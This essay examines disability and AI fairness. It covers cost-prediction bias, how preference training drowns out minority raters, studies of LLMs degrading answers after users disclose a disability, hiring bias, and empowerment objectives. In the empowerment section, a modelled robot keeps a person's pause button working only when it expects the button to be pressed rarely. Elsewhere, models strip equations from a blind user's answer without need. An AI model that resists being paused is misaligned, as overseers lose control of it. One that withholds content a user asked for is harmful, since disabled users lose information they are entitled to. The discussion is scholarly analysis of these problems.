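Bennett and Keyes's first example is software that diagnoses autism from children's expressions and movements. Developers train it on data from children who already have a diagnosis, so it may miss girls and children of color, whom doctors have been less likely to diagnose. More varied data could reduce that gap, but the software would still strengthen doctors' authority to decide who counts as autistic. Bennett and Keyes also doubt that an earlier diagnosis is always better, because it can lead to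 harmful therapies.

Bennett and Keyes's second example is software that uses a camera to describe the world to blind people. Such software often fails to recognize household objects that are more common in poorer or non-Western homes. Developers could fix this too, but doing so would also improve technology that the police can use for surveillance. Bennett and Keyes also worry that people will trust the software over the user's own judgment.

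The argument is stronger for diagnosis than for object recognition. If a diagnosis leads to harm, making it equally accurate for everyone harms more children. But a blind person who wants to know what is in a can is clearly better off if the software recognizes it, and can still use a cane and their own judgment. Bennett and Keyes themselves call fairness "an improvement over inaction".

Defenders of measurement can reply that a measured gap gives engineers something to fix and lets everyone else check whether they have fixed it. For instance, adjusting time-outs and other settings for people who stutter greatly reduced errors. It is harder to tell whether a company has dealt with an objection about power. But this reply works only if someone has measured the right thing.

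### Choosing what to predict

The best-known case of measuring the wrong thing concerned race. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm that identified patients with complex needs so they could receive extra help. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care, and less was spent on Black patients because they had unequal access to care. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

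An audit of the algorithm's errors could have missed this problem. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the predictions of cost were equally accurate for Black and white patients, so worst-group training would have had no gap in accuracy to close. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with how ill the patients were.

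The case supports both sides of the argument about fairness. Bennett and Keyes are right that equal accuracy can coexist with serious injustice. But measurement was needed to expose the injustice, and it led to a repair. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was much fairer and more accurate, though it notes that their findings came from one algorithm at one medical center. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* credits Obermeyer and colleagues with showing that predicting medical need more directly can improve both accuracy and equity.

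The same fault could affect disabled patients. Suppose two people each need $10,000 of care next year, but one will receive only $6,000 worth because her clinic has no examination table she can get onto. A model that accurately predicts spending on their care will rank her lower, even though their needs are equal. A disabled person who takes an expensive drug but is otherwise stable would instead rank higher than their need for extra help warrants.

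Predicting need instead of spending requires deciding what counts as need. Newman-Griffis and colleagues point out that someone with chronic pain may have a qualifying diagnosis but face few limits on daily life, thanks to good medication and support. Someone else may have arthritis that makes it very hard to get around, but no qualifying diagnosis. A benefits tool trained to find qualifying diagnoses would select the first person, while one trained to find barriers to daily activities would select the second. Either tool could have an error rate of zero by its own definition of need and still look badly wrong by the other's.

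The definition of disability also affects what the tool recommends. For the same wheelchair user, a healthcare tool built on the medical model might suggest targets for treatment, one built on the social model might suggest a ramp or a different device, and one built on the relational model might suggest an introduction to disabled people with similar goals. Even a good definition is of little use without the right records. For example, curb-cut surveys can't help a tool assess a new applicant if they cover only the neighborhoods of people who already receive benefits.

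Even after choosing a definition, designers have to decide which mistakes matter more. Newman-Griffis and colleagues suggest that a tool gathering evidence for a human benefits reviewer should include too much rather than too little, because the reviewer can ignore an irrelevant page more easily than notice a missing one. A loss function that weighted both mistakes equally would not reflect that difference.

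### Harms that an error rate leaves out

Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri searched the literature for every kind of algorithmic harm to disabled people, including harms that no one had measured as errors. They identified 423 publications, mostly from computing conferences and journals between 2019 and 2023, and kept the 76 that discussed such harms in detail. In these, they recorded 175 instances of harm, sorted them using an existing classification, and grouped them into 48 themes.

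The counts don't show how common each harm is in the world. Wang and colleagues chose publications that focus on people using technology, which helps explain why only about 10% of the harms concerned the distribution of resources such as jobs, housing and healthcare. A third of the publications mentioned blind or visually impaired people, and far fewer mentioned people with motor, learning or cognitive disabilities.

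The review also shows that a standard error measure can overlook what disabled users need. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people have more trouble with punctuation errors in captions than with misspelled words, but the usual word error rate doesn't reflect this difference. A developer could lower that rate while making the captions harder for these users to follow.

The researchers added three harms to the existing classification. One is that algorithms can make the medical model seem like the only legitimate view of disability, for example by treating autism purely as a defect to detect. Another is the rushed or forced adoption of assistive technology. An employer might replace a sign language interpreter with cheap automatic translation that meets the minimum legal requirement but leaves a deaf employee unable to follow a meeting. Even if the software improved every year, the employee would still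 be worse off than with the interpreter.

The third is that people may be unable to check a system's output. Suppose automatic captions get 5% of words wrong for everyone. A hearing viewer who catches four out of five mistakes is misled by 1% of the words. A deaf viewer who can't compare the captions with the sound may be misled by all 5%.

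## What language models learn from averaged human preferences

Developers can count the errors in a caption because it has a correct wording, but most questions people ask a chatbot have many acceptable answers. Developers therefore pay people, called *raters*, to compare answers, and then train the model to write the kind of answer they prefer. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

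### From comparisons to a reward model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for directions from a train station to a museum, and it writes two answers. Answer X gives a short route that includes a flight of steps. Answer Y gives the same route and adds a paragraph on how to avoid the steps. Each rater reads both and picks one.

The developer assumes that every answer has a score, u, and that the scores of two answers determine how often raters prefer one to the other. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a rater prefers X to Y is e^u(X) / (e^u(X) + e^u(Y)). That chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if X scores one point higher.

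A *reward model* learns these scores from the raters' choices. The training penalty for each comparison is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If 95% of raters prefer X, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives X a 95% probability of being chosen. Under the formula, the two scores then differ by ln(95/5), or about 2.94.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Suppose the original model gave X and Y equally often. If the penalty has the same weight as the reward, the trained model will give X 95% of the time. Halving the penalty raises this to 99.7%, and with no penalty the model will always give X. A minority of 5% can therefore have almost no influence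 on what the finished model writes. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model, but many use the same formula.

### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose the 5% who prefer Y simply like detailed directions. If everyone else gains 1 unit of welfare from X, the shorter answer, and these raters lose 1, X is better by 0.9 units on average. Now suppose the 5% use wheelchairs and lose 50 units each, because X would leave them stuck at the bottom of the steps. Y is then better by 1.55 units on average. The learned gap is 2.94 in both cases because the raters make the same choices.

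Sen's planner gave a disabled man less income because he gained less from each unit of it. The wheelchair users here lose even though they have far more at stake than anyone else.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data. In the paper's example, a chatbot for college applicants learns from customers who are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which saves most users a little time but may deprive a few of their best chance of paying for college.

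Given unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a reward model trained on pooled choices provably ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. With only two answers, this is the same as majority rule. With more, the winner can depend on which other answers are included. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 60% of its comparisons. Y wins 40% of those against X and all of those against Z, an average of 70%, so Y gets the highest score although most raters prefer X. This effect helps a large minority much more than a small one. If the split were 95% to 5%, Y would overtake X only if the list included at least 19 answers like Z.

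The Borda count in effect uses only how each person ranks the answers. A wheelchair user can rank X no lower than last, and someone who finds it slightly dull can rank it last too. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always identify the answer with the highest average welfare from such comparisons alone, however many there are. Pooling does no harm if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, as it may when raters are tired or in a hurry. But a flight of steps on only one route doesn't affect every answer in the same way.

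Developers could ask raters how much each answer matters to them, which would capture some of the missing information but also give raters a reason to exaggerate. The Borda count has a similar weakness, since raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Who does the rating

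No leading developer seems to publish how many of its raters are disabled. Tang and colleagues write that AI projects often treat non-disabled people's labels as the truth, even in tools meant for disabled users. Disabled people often only supply training data or comment on a finished system. These observations concern AI for disabled people more than the training of general chatbots, so they are only indirect evidence about who compares chatbots' answers.

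A representative group of raters would help with questions that concern many disabled people. The World Health Organization estimates that about 16% of people have a significant disability. But far fewer use a wheelchair, and fewer still communicate through an eye-tracking device, so people in these groups would remain a small minority of the raters, even on the questions that matter most to them.

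Some ways of cleaning the data reduce a minority's influence further. Suppose a developer shows each pair of answers to three raters and records only the majority's choice. If 5% of raters prefer Y, at least two of the three will prefer it only 0.7% of the time. The learned gap rises from 2.94 to 4.92, and the developer may think the data have become more reliable.

### When users say they are disabled

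Users can reveal the hidden context. If a user mentions a wheelchair when asking for directions, the reward model can learn that Y is the better answer. But this only works if the model uses the information properly, and there is some evidence that models misuse it.

Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, asked five open-weight models 500 difficult questions from ten subjects, with and without one of 26 statements or earlier messages revealing a disability. This produced 65,000 pairs of answers. In one pair, the model had to derive the Black–Scholes equation, which traders use to price options. Without any mention of disability, it gave the full derivation. When the user had earlier asked for help with a screen reader, the answer contained no equations and compared options to insurance. Screen readers can read properly formatted equations aloud, so leaving them out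 was unnecessary.

The researchers scored how much technical content each answer lost, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.34, with the largest losses in physics and mathematics and the smallest in medicine. Some of the 0.34 is ordinary variation, because the score can't be negative and two answers to the same question usually differ somewhat even if nobody mentions a disability. The earlier messages also changed the conversation in ways unrelated to disability. A user who had first asked for a cake recipe might have received a less technical answer too.

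Other results are harder to explain away. The reading level, which could have moved in either direction, fell by about 0.9 school grades. When 100 people with relevant backgrounds compared pairs of answers, they favored the one written without the disclosure 82.4% of the time on a question about access to knowledge.

Upadhyay and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, but only on prompts that had produced large losses in the open models. The tests therefore show that the problem occurred in commercial models but not how common it was, and newer models have since replaced all three. The researchers did not examine how the models were trained, so they don't attribute the effect to preference training. Even so, a user may have to either hide a disability and get the wrong directions or mention it and get a worse physics lesson.

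### Disabled people as judges

For *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four people with experience of disability judged 525 answers from Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Two of them read each answer, and a fifth person settled disagreements. They judged 23.6% of the answers harmful, including one that told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was cooked. About half of the prompts were written to provoke a bad answer, but 13.9% of the answers to ordinary questions were also judged harmful.

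The two judges disagreed on 27.2% of the answers, and their agreement on whether an answer was pitying was barely better than chance. Kim and colleagues interpret the disagreement as reflecting real differences in experience and in what communities find acceptable. A developer who hired only disabled raters would still have to decide how to combine their choices, and the other raters could outvote someone with an unusual disability.

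Models can also assess people's remarks for ableism. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), disabled participants agreed equally with GPT-4o's notes on ableist language and those by trained members of the disability community. They preferred GPT-4o's notes overall, partly for their accessible style, but valued the emotional depth of the human ones.

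An earlier study had less encouraging results. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 175 ableist comments and 25 that were not ableist, mostly from social media. They asked 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four models to rate the comments from 1 to 10. The average ratings follow.

| Rated by | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
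|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

Three of the four models rated general toxicity lower than disabled people did, and their ratings did not differ significantly from non-disabled people's. But GPT-4 Turbo and Claude rated ableism higher on average than disabled people did. These two models could evidently recognize ableism but gave it less weight when the question didn't mention it. We would expect this if they had learned what counts as toxic mostly from non-disabled people, though the study didn't trace the cause.

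Averages also hide large errors on individual comments. Disabled people gave a toxicity rating of 9.67 to a comment telling someone to consider autism a gift because it makes people smart, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 3.80. Claude gave an ableism rating of 6.6 to a comment explaining that a word is a slur against people with dwarfism, while disabled people gave it 1.33. A moderation system that overrated such comments could remove posts by the people it was supposed to protect. All four models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on current ones.

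### Hiring tests

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) reports the largest recent hiring experiment. Twenty-nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each made 70,800 choices between pairs of invented candidates for 177 occupations. The résumés stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status, and the researchers adjusted for differences in qualifications.

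Models trained to follow instructions chose disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates. They chose women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. The researchers then compared ten of these models with versions that had only learned to predict text. The further training had increased the disability penalty by 152%. The published figures imply that it grew from roughly 3% to 8% in these ten pairs.

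The original versions gave qualifications little weight, so their choices were close to random. Further training more than tripled the weight on every qualification. The disability penalty grew too, but it shrank relative to the weight on a year of education, for example. That comparison matters little to a rejected applicant, but it suggests that training made the models more sensitive to almost everything on a résumé, not to disability in particular. The paper's title also uses "alignment" for all of the further training, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from averaging raters' preferences.

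Wang, Shen and Thaler searched Olmo 3's training data, which its developer publishes in full, for a cause of the hiring penalty. Among 110,295 safety examples, 4.6% mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Examples supporting equality for disabled people were 34% less common than those supporting gender equality and 40% less common than those supporting racial equality. The model is trained to imitate these examples, which are not comparisons made by raters. The gap is consistent with the hiring results, but the researchers didn't test whether adding the missing examples and retraining the model would remove the penalty.

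Human employers did much worse than the models. In the experiments that Wang, Shen and Thaler use for comparison, applicants who disclosed a disability received 41% fewer positive responses. The employers were deciding whether to reply to an application, while the models had to choose between two candidates, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the difference is large enough that replacing a typical employer with one of these models might well help disabled applicants.

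In the best-known earlier test, Kate Glazko and colleagues (2024) found that GPT models penalized disability-related credentials when screening résumés, according to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026). Such results may not apply to newer models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 14 models and found that racial and gender bias had reversed direction between generations. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men by 1.92 percentage points, while models from 2024 onward favored women or showed no gap. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) points out that disability gets less attention in this research.

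A model can also choose fairly and still talk about disabled people in harmful ways. For *ABLEIST* (2025), Phutane, Jung and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, write 2,820 conversations between hiring managers about a candidate. At least one of eight kinds of harm, such as treating the person as an inspiration or doubting their competence, appeared in 99.7% of conversations about disabled candidates and 43.3% of those about candidates with no stated identity.

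Those percentages probably overstate the problem. The prompt gave few facts about the candidate, so the managers were likely to discuss the disability. The researchers also counted a remark that someone could be just as productive with the right tools, which many disabled applicants might be glad to hear from an employer. But the managers also asked how a blind woman could control a classroom, and four widely used toxicity detectors flagged none of the conversations.

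### How models trade one life for another

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to infer models' values from thousands of choices between two outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or another. They then fitted a utility to each outcome. The utility of N lives in a given group was a × ln(N) + b, where a and b could differ between groups. An *exchange rate* is the number of lives in one group that has the same utility as one life in another. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

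The logarithm makes these rates sensitive to small differences. If a is 1 for both groups, a difference of only 2.3 in b produces an exchange rate of ten to one. A model's modest preference could therefore look shocking when expressed in lives.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues showed that the values also depend on the task. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make such choices either in isolation or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, but 60.8% of outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two of the tasks. For the typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest. They calculated rates by dividing one utility by another instead of comparing numbers of lives, so this isn't a direct check of the ten-to-one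 figure. It is still a good reason not to assume that a rate measured with one kind of prompt holds for the same model on other tasks.

In their main experiments, *Utility Engineering* compared lives by country and the well-being of particular individuals, and Trhlik and colleagues compared lives by region. Neither compared disabled with non-disabled people. The triage and rescue experiments that varied disability mostly found that models favored disabled people. Nobody seems to have used this method to measure how many years of life with a disability a current model would trade for one year without it.

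### Giving the minority more weight

One fix is to maximize the reward of the least satisfied group. Suppose answer Z gives the short route and one sentence about avoiding the steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 95% give X a 1 and Z a 0.9, while the 5% give X a 0 and Z a 0.9. X has the higher average, 0.95 to 0.9, but Z's lowest group score is 0.9, compared with 0 for X.

In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a version of this called MaxMin-RLHF. It groups raters by their choices, learns a reward model for each group, and trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group's is lowest. They reported that it improved results for minority groups by more than 33% without worsening the majority's. The groups differed in tastes, such as preferred answer length, not in disability.

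The method has to compare scores between groups, which raters' choices don't justify. Adding 10 to every score in one group doesn't change the choices predicted for that group, but it could make another group look the least satisfied. The method also can't distinguish people who would get stuck at the steps from people who merely like detail, because it still learns from raters' choices.

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one reward model but have it predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that raters disagree, and the developer can investigate the disagreement or choose answers by the low end of their range. They tested this on data that mixed the goals of being helpful and avoiding harm. An ordinary reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Scoring each answer at the 1st percentile of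 its predicted range cut this to 13.4% with the better of two versions. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

This would protect wheelchair users in the museum example if the model learned that X scores very badly for 5% of people. It would do less for someone whose needs only one person in a thousand shares, because the lowest 1% might not include them. It can also give a veto to people who object to any mention of disability.

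A written principle can cover a need however few raters have it. In a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two answers against a list of principles, and its choices replace some of those made by human raters. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them. One of the resulting principles was to prefer answers that are accessible and adaptable for disabled people. On a test covering nine social categories, including disability, the model they trained on this list showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's own list. It did about as well as the other model on language and mathematics.

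A principle still needs careful wording. A model told to be "accessible" might remove the equations from a blind student's answer. In the experiment by Upadhyay and colleagues, this happened without any such instruction. They recommend changing the format for accessibility and leaving the content alone unless the user asks for something simpler.

### The majority's claim

Defenders of pooled preferences can reply that counting everyone's choice equally is democratic. If 95% of people want a short answer, a developer that overrules them puts its own judgment above theirs. Letting a company decide which minorities deserve protection could also go badly, particularly for minorities it has never thought about.

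But raters differ from an electorate because a company chooses and pays them, and they usually compare answers without hearing from the people the answers will affect. Democracies also don't decide everything by majority vote, and many protect disabled people's rights by law. The public vote on principles is a better example of democracy than pooled ratings, and it produced a rule in favor of disabled people.

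Replacing citizens with simulations would further weaken the democratic claim. *Utility Engineering* used language models to play citizens with profiles drawn from census data, then trained a small model to match the simulated citizens' preferences. The model's agreement with the simulated majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that developers can move a model's values toward a chosen target, but no disabled person had to take part in choosing that target.

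Majority rule also makes most sense when everyone has to live with the same decision. A town can build only one bridge at a given spot, but a chatbot can give a wheelchair user different directions from everyone else with almost no burden on anyone. Majority rule is easier to justify when a model needs a single policy for all users, such as one on which dangerous requests to refuse. Even then, pooled comparisons measure only how many people prefer each policy, not how much anyone would lose under it, and they leave out people who can't compare two answers.

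## Independence and productivity as measures of human benefit

A developer who doesn't want to rely on raters' votes can define benefit in advance, for example as more output, independence or choice. Such a definition may rank people's lives before the system allocates anything among them.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence in its April 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web reported on the charter that month in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018).

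The definition sets a threshold for machines and implies nothing about the worth of people. A crane can lift more than any person without making weak people matter less. The charter addresses benefit separately, in its mission for such systems to benefit all of humanity, which presumably includes people who do no paid work.

The charter doesn't explain what makes work economically valuable. The usual measures of national income leave out most unpaid care. Suppose Ben's mother looks after him for 15 hours a week, and a neighbor does the same for her own son. If each woman instead paid the other $20 an hour to look after her son, national income would rise by $600 a week, though neither man would get any more care. One could still call the unpaid care economically valuable, because replacing it would cost money. But a developer that tests its systems only on tasks with a market price will leave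 it out. The charter's definition also covers only "most" economically valuable work, so a system could meet it without being able to help anyone out of bed.

The more serious problem is using output to measure how much people benefit. Suppose two people need the same speech device. With it, one would earn $20,000 more a year. The other will never have a paid job but could use it to talk to her children. A system that maximizes output gives the device to the first person, however much the second would gain.

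Some philosophers have openly applied this kind of measure to people. David Gauthier treats justice as a bargain among people who all gain from cooperating. Nussbaum's *As deficiências e o contrato social* opens with a passage in which he calls talk of enabling disabled people to live productive lives a euphemism when the services they need exceed anything they could produce. His conclusion is hard to avoid if people are measured by their output, which is a good reason to doubt that measure.

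OpenAI's more recent statements combine output with other aims. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* reports that, in its new principles, the company promises "universal prosperity" through productivity gains that reach as many people as possible. Higher output could pay for more care. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also mentions helping people pursue their own goals and increasing their capabilities. Someone who earns nothing can benefit in that way, but a designer would need some way to measure the benefit.

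### Measuring a person's power to reach their goals

One candidate is *empowerment*, a measure that the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It captures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next:

E = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the person's action and S′ is the state of the world that results. I is the *mutual information* between them, meaning how much an observer would learn about the result from knowing the action. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If each of eight actions reliably leads to a different result, E is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the same thing happens whatever the person does, E is zero. An AI system can maximize E without information about what the person wants.

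Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed counting the goals a person can reach instead. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give a revised version and derive most of it from axioms. A person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over every goal g that the person might have, and C(g) is their chance of reaching it if they try, reduced for any delay. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and they favor 2. This rewards reliability. Two goals that a person can certainly reach give 1 bit of power, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 4 × 0.25 = 1, and so zero bits.

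Suppose Lena can't get out of bed without help. Of the eight ways she might spend an evening, she can manage two alone: reading and phoning a friend. If we ignore delays, the formula gives these results.

| Lena's situation | Sum over goals | Power |
|---|---|---|
| She has no assistant | 2 | 1 bit |
| An assistant follows her instructions | 8 | 3 bits |
| The same assistant turns up only half the time | 3.5 | 1.8 bits |
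| An aide takes her to the same club every evening | 1 | 0 bits |

A measure that counted only what Lena does without help would give her 1 bit in each of the first three rows. A system maximizing it might spend its whole budget teaching her to sit up unaided, and the measure would not fall if the state cut her assistant's hours, as Massachusetts cut those of Dow's assistant.

Heitzig and Potham's formula avoids this because it takes into account what other people and the AI will do when it calculates a person's chance of reaching a goal. But the result depends on how the system models those people. The system averages over the goals that others might have, so if it treats Lena's assistant as a stranger with plans of her own, it will badly underestimate what Lena can do. Its model has to reflect that assistants usually do what the person they work for asks.

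The last row also shows that being helped is not enough. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that a state can remain reachable for someone entirely because of what others do, while her own actions make less and less difference. This loss would show up in a measure of empowerment, but not in a measure of which states are reachable.

Yang and colleagues built simulated grids in which an AI assistant moved boxes to increase one user's empowerment while a bystander pursued their own goals. The bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27–96% of the grids, depending on the conditions. The rate depended heavily on the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. In an office, an assistant that reserved scarce meeting rooms to keep a manager's options open could similarly reduce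 the options of a colleague who uses a wheelchair, especially if only one room has step-free access.

This version of empowerment uses the actions people actually take, instead of the maximum over all the actions they could take, so someone who likes routine can score low. If Lena could do any of eight things but always chooses to read, her actions carry no information and her score is zero, the same as if nobody let her choose.

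### What the formula does for people with little power

To combine different people's power, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum now runs over people and ξ controls how much priority goes to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, maximizing P means minimizing the sum of the reciprocals of people's goal counts. That is the strong priority rule that gave Sen's disabled man 61 of the 100 units. With ξ = 2, if four people each have a reliable choice between two goals, no gain to three of them can justify taking the fourth person's choice away.

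A disabled person with few options would therefore get substantial protection. However, some of the formula's other features could work against them.

Heitzig and Potham want the system to allow for human error, because people make mistakes when a menu has too many options. They calculate that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β represents how reliably the person picks the option that serves their goal. With ζ = 2, a person whose β is 3 would get about 19 options, and one whose β is 1 would get about 2. Suppose Lena uses an eye tracker that often misreads her. A system that attributes the errors to her would take away most of her choices, even though a better eye tracker would restore them. The formula rewards the system for improving a person's β, provided the system's model treats β as changeable.

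Asking for confirmation is a better way to handle errors because it leaves the decision with the person. In another example, someone makes a mistake 10% of the time, and the robot asks once before acting.

The preference for reliability also affects which goals the system pursues first. Raising the chance of reaching a goal from 90% to 100% adds 0.19 to the sum, while raising it from zero to 10% adds only 0.01. A system that can make only small improvements will therefore perfect what Lena can already nearly do before it starts on anything she currently can't.

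Reliance on the robot itself creates a different problem, because the people who depend on it most could have the least control over it. In one model, a person can pause the robot but loses its help while it is paused. When that help raised the person's power from 90 bits to 100, the robot left the pause button working only if it expected the person to press it less than about one time in 11. By Heitzig and Potham's approximation, the limit would be about one time in two if the help added only 2 bits.

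Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could discourage dependence on the system by having it assume that it might break down. This needn't penalize Lena. The system would have a reason to keep a human assistant available, but no reason to refuse to help someone who has no alternative, since help that may fail still gives that person more power than no help.

### Control over one's life

Decades before anyone proposed these formulas, the independent living movement had rejected the idea that independence means doing things alone. Ed Roberts, whom polio had paralyzed from the neck down, co-founded the Center for Independent Living in Berkeley, California, in 1972. He needed help with almost every physical task, and he directed the people who gave it. A United Nations comment on the right to live independently traces the idea of independent living to disabled people who asserted control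 over their lives by creating support such as personal assistance.

Suppose Lena could dress herself in two hours, or in 15 minutes with her assistant. A therapist who counts unaided tasks will call her more independent if she dresses alone. By the movement's definition, she is more independent with the assistant, as long as she decides what to wear and when to get up, because she has another hour and 45 minutes to spend as she likes.

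Designers of assistive technology were slow to adopt this definition. According to *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026), early researchers judged devices by measures such as how many tasks users completed and how soon they could manage alone. Branham gives the example of a wearable device that directs a blind traveler through an airport, replacing a sighted guide. Some travelers will welcome that, but others prefer to go with a companion.

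*Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design* (Bennett, Brady and Branham, 2018) proposed looking at how people create access together, and at the often understated work that disabled people contribute to it. A designer who used this approach at the airport would study the traveler and the guide as a pair. The traveler may know the terminal better, and the guide may need to learn when to stop talking. Bennett and colleagues intended this approach to complement independence, not replace it.

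They left open how to choose between the two. Help can also be stifling. Jang and colleagues cite research in which people with intellectual disabilities gained a sense of belonging from working with personal assistants but became vulnerable to the assistants' schedules and attitudes. After closely reading 90 papers, they conclude that researchers in the field have often written "autonomy" when they meant independence. They would ask "Do they get to decide?" instead of "Can they do it?"

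On their account, a person is dependent when someone else imposes the terms, whether or not anyone is helping. If the state replaced Lena's assistant with a robot against her wishes, she might complete more tasks without human help and still be more dependent. This definition seems the right correction to an objective that rewards independence. It also explains why an assistant who follows Lena's instructions gives her 3 bits while the nightly trip to the club gives her none.

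### People who cannot direct their own support

Control is a much less useful measure for someone who can't tell an assistant what to do. Kittay's daughter, Sesha, has cerebral palsy and a severe cognitive disability. She doesn't speak and needs help with all her daily care. In *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, Kittay describes her as a sociable woman who loves music and playing in water.

Sesha moved into a group home when she was 32. The director saw staff wheeling her from the bathroom to her bedroom in a towel, along a corridor where male residents and staff might see her. The director considered this an affront to Sesha's dignity and had an equipment room converted into a more private bedroom. Kittay approved but wondered what the affront had been, since Sesha may not have felt any embarrassment.

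Under an empowerment objective, the director would get no credit for the move. People could see Sesha in a towel before it and couldn't afterward, but nothing she did affected this in either case. Each arrangement produces one certain outcome, so her power is zero bits in both. A designer could give the new room a higher score by counting privacy as a goal and leaving out its opposite. But the objective would no longer be neutral between goals, and the designer would be writing a list of what is good for people.

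Martha Nussbaum, whose threshold of basic capabilities Stein criticized, has written such a list. Its ten central capabilities include bodily integrity, play, relationships with others, practical reasoning and control over one's political and material surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains that she wants constitutions to guarantee everyone that threshold. On this view, Sesha has a claim to privacy whether or not she can ask for it.

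Kittay thinks Nussbaum's list of capabilities is a good account of what people are owed, but she objects to using it as a norm of human functioning. She quotes Nussbaum's claim that a life without any possibility of exercising certain capabilities is not fully a human life. Kittay's daughter Sesha can't take part in politics or, as far as anyone can tell, reason about how to live. Nussbaum regards Sesha's life as human but tragic. Kittay answers that Sesha's life is full of joy and love, and that the tragedy is society's failure to include people like her.

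Kittay may read the norm too strictly, because the same passage includes the phrase "if enough are impossible", which suggests that missing one or two capabilities would not be decisive. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum also defends keeping a single list for everyone, partly because a shorter list for people with cognitive disabilities would let governments stop trying. This practical argument is strong, since a state that had decided in advance that Sesha couldn't learn would have no reason to pay for a teacher.

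The two uses of the list would lead to different AI objectives. If a system treats each capability as something it owes people, Sesha's shortfalls give her a claim to more help. If it instead scores lives by the number of capabilities people have reached, and Sesha has reached six of the ten, a year of her life counts as 0.6 of a year, and the objections to QALYs apply again.

Kittay looks for a basis for equal worth that doesn't depend on any ability. She draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that dependence is a normal part of life. Everyone starts out dependent, most people become dependent again through illness or old age, and disability is a matter of degree on a scale that includes everyone. As Kittay reports, MacIntyre also holds that people learn to reason about how to act only because others looked after them first.

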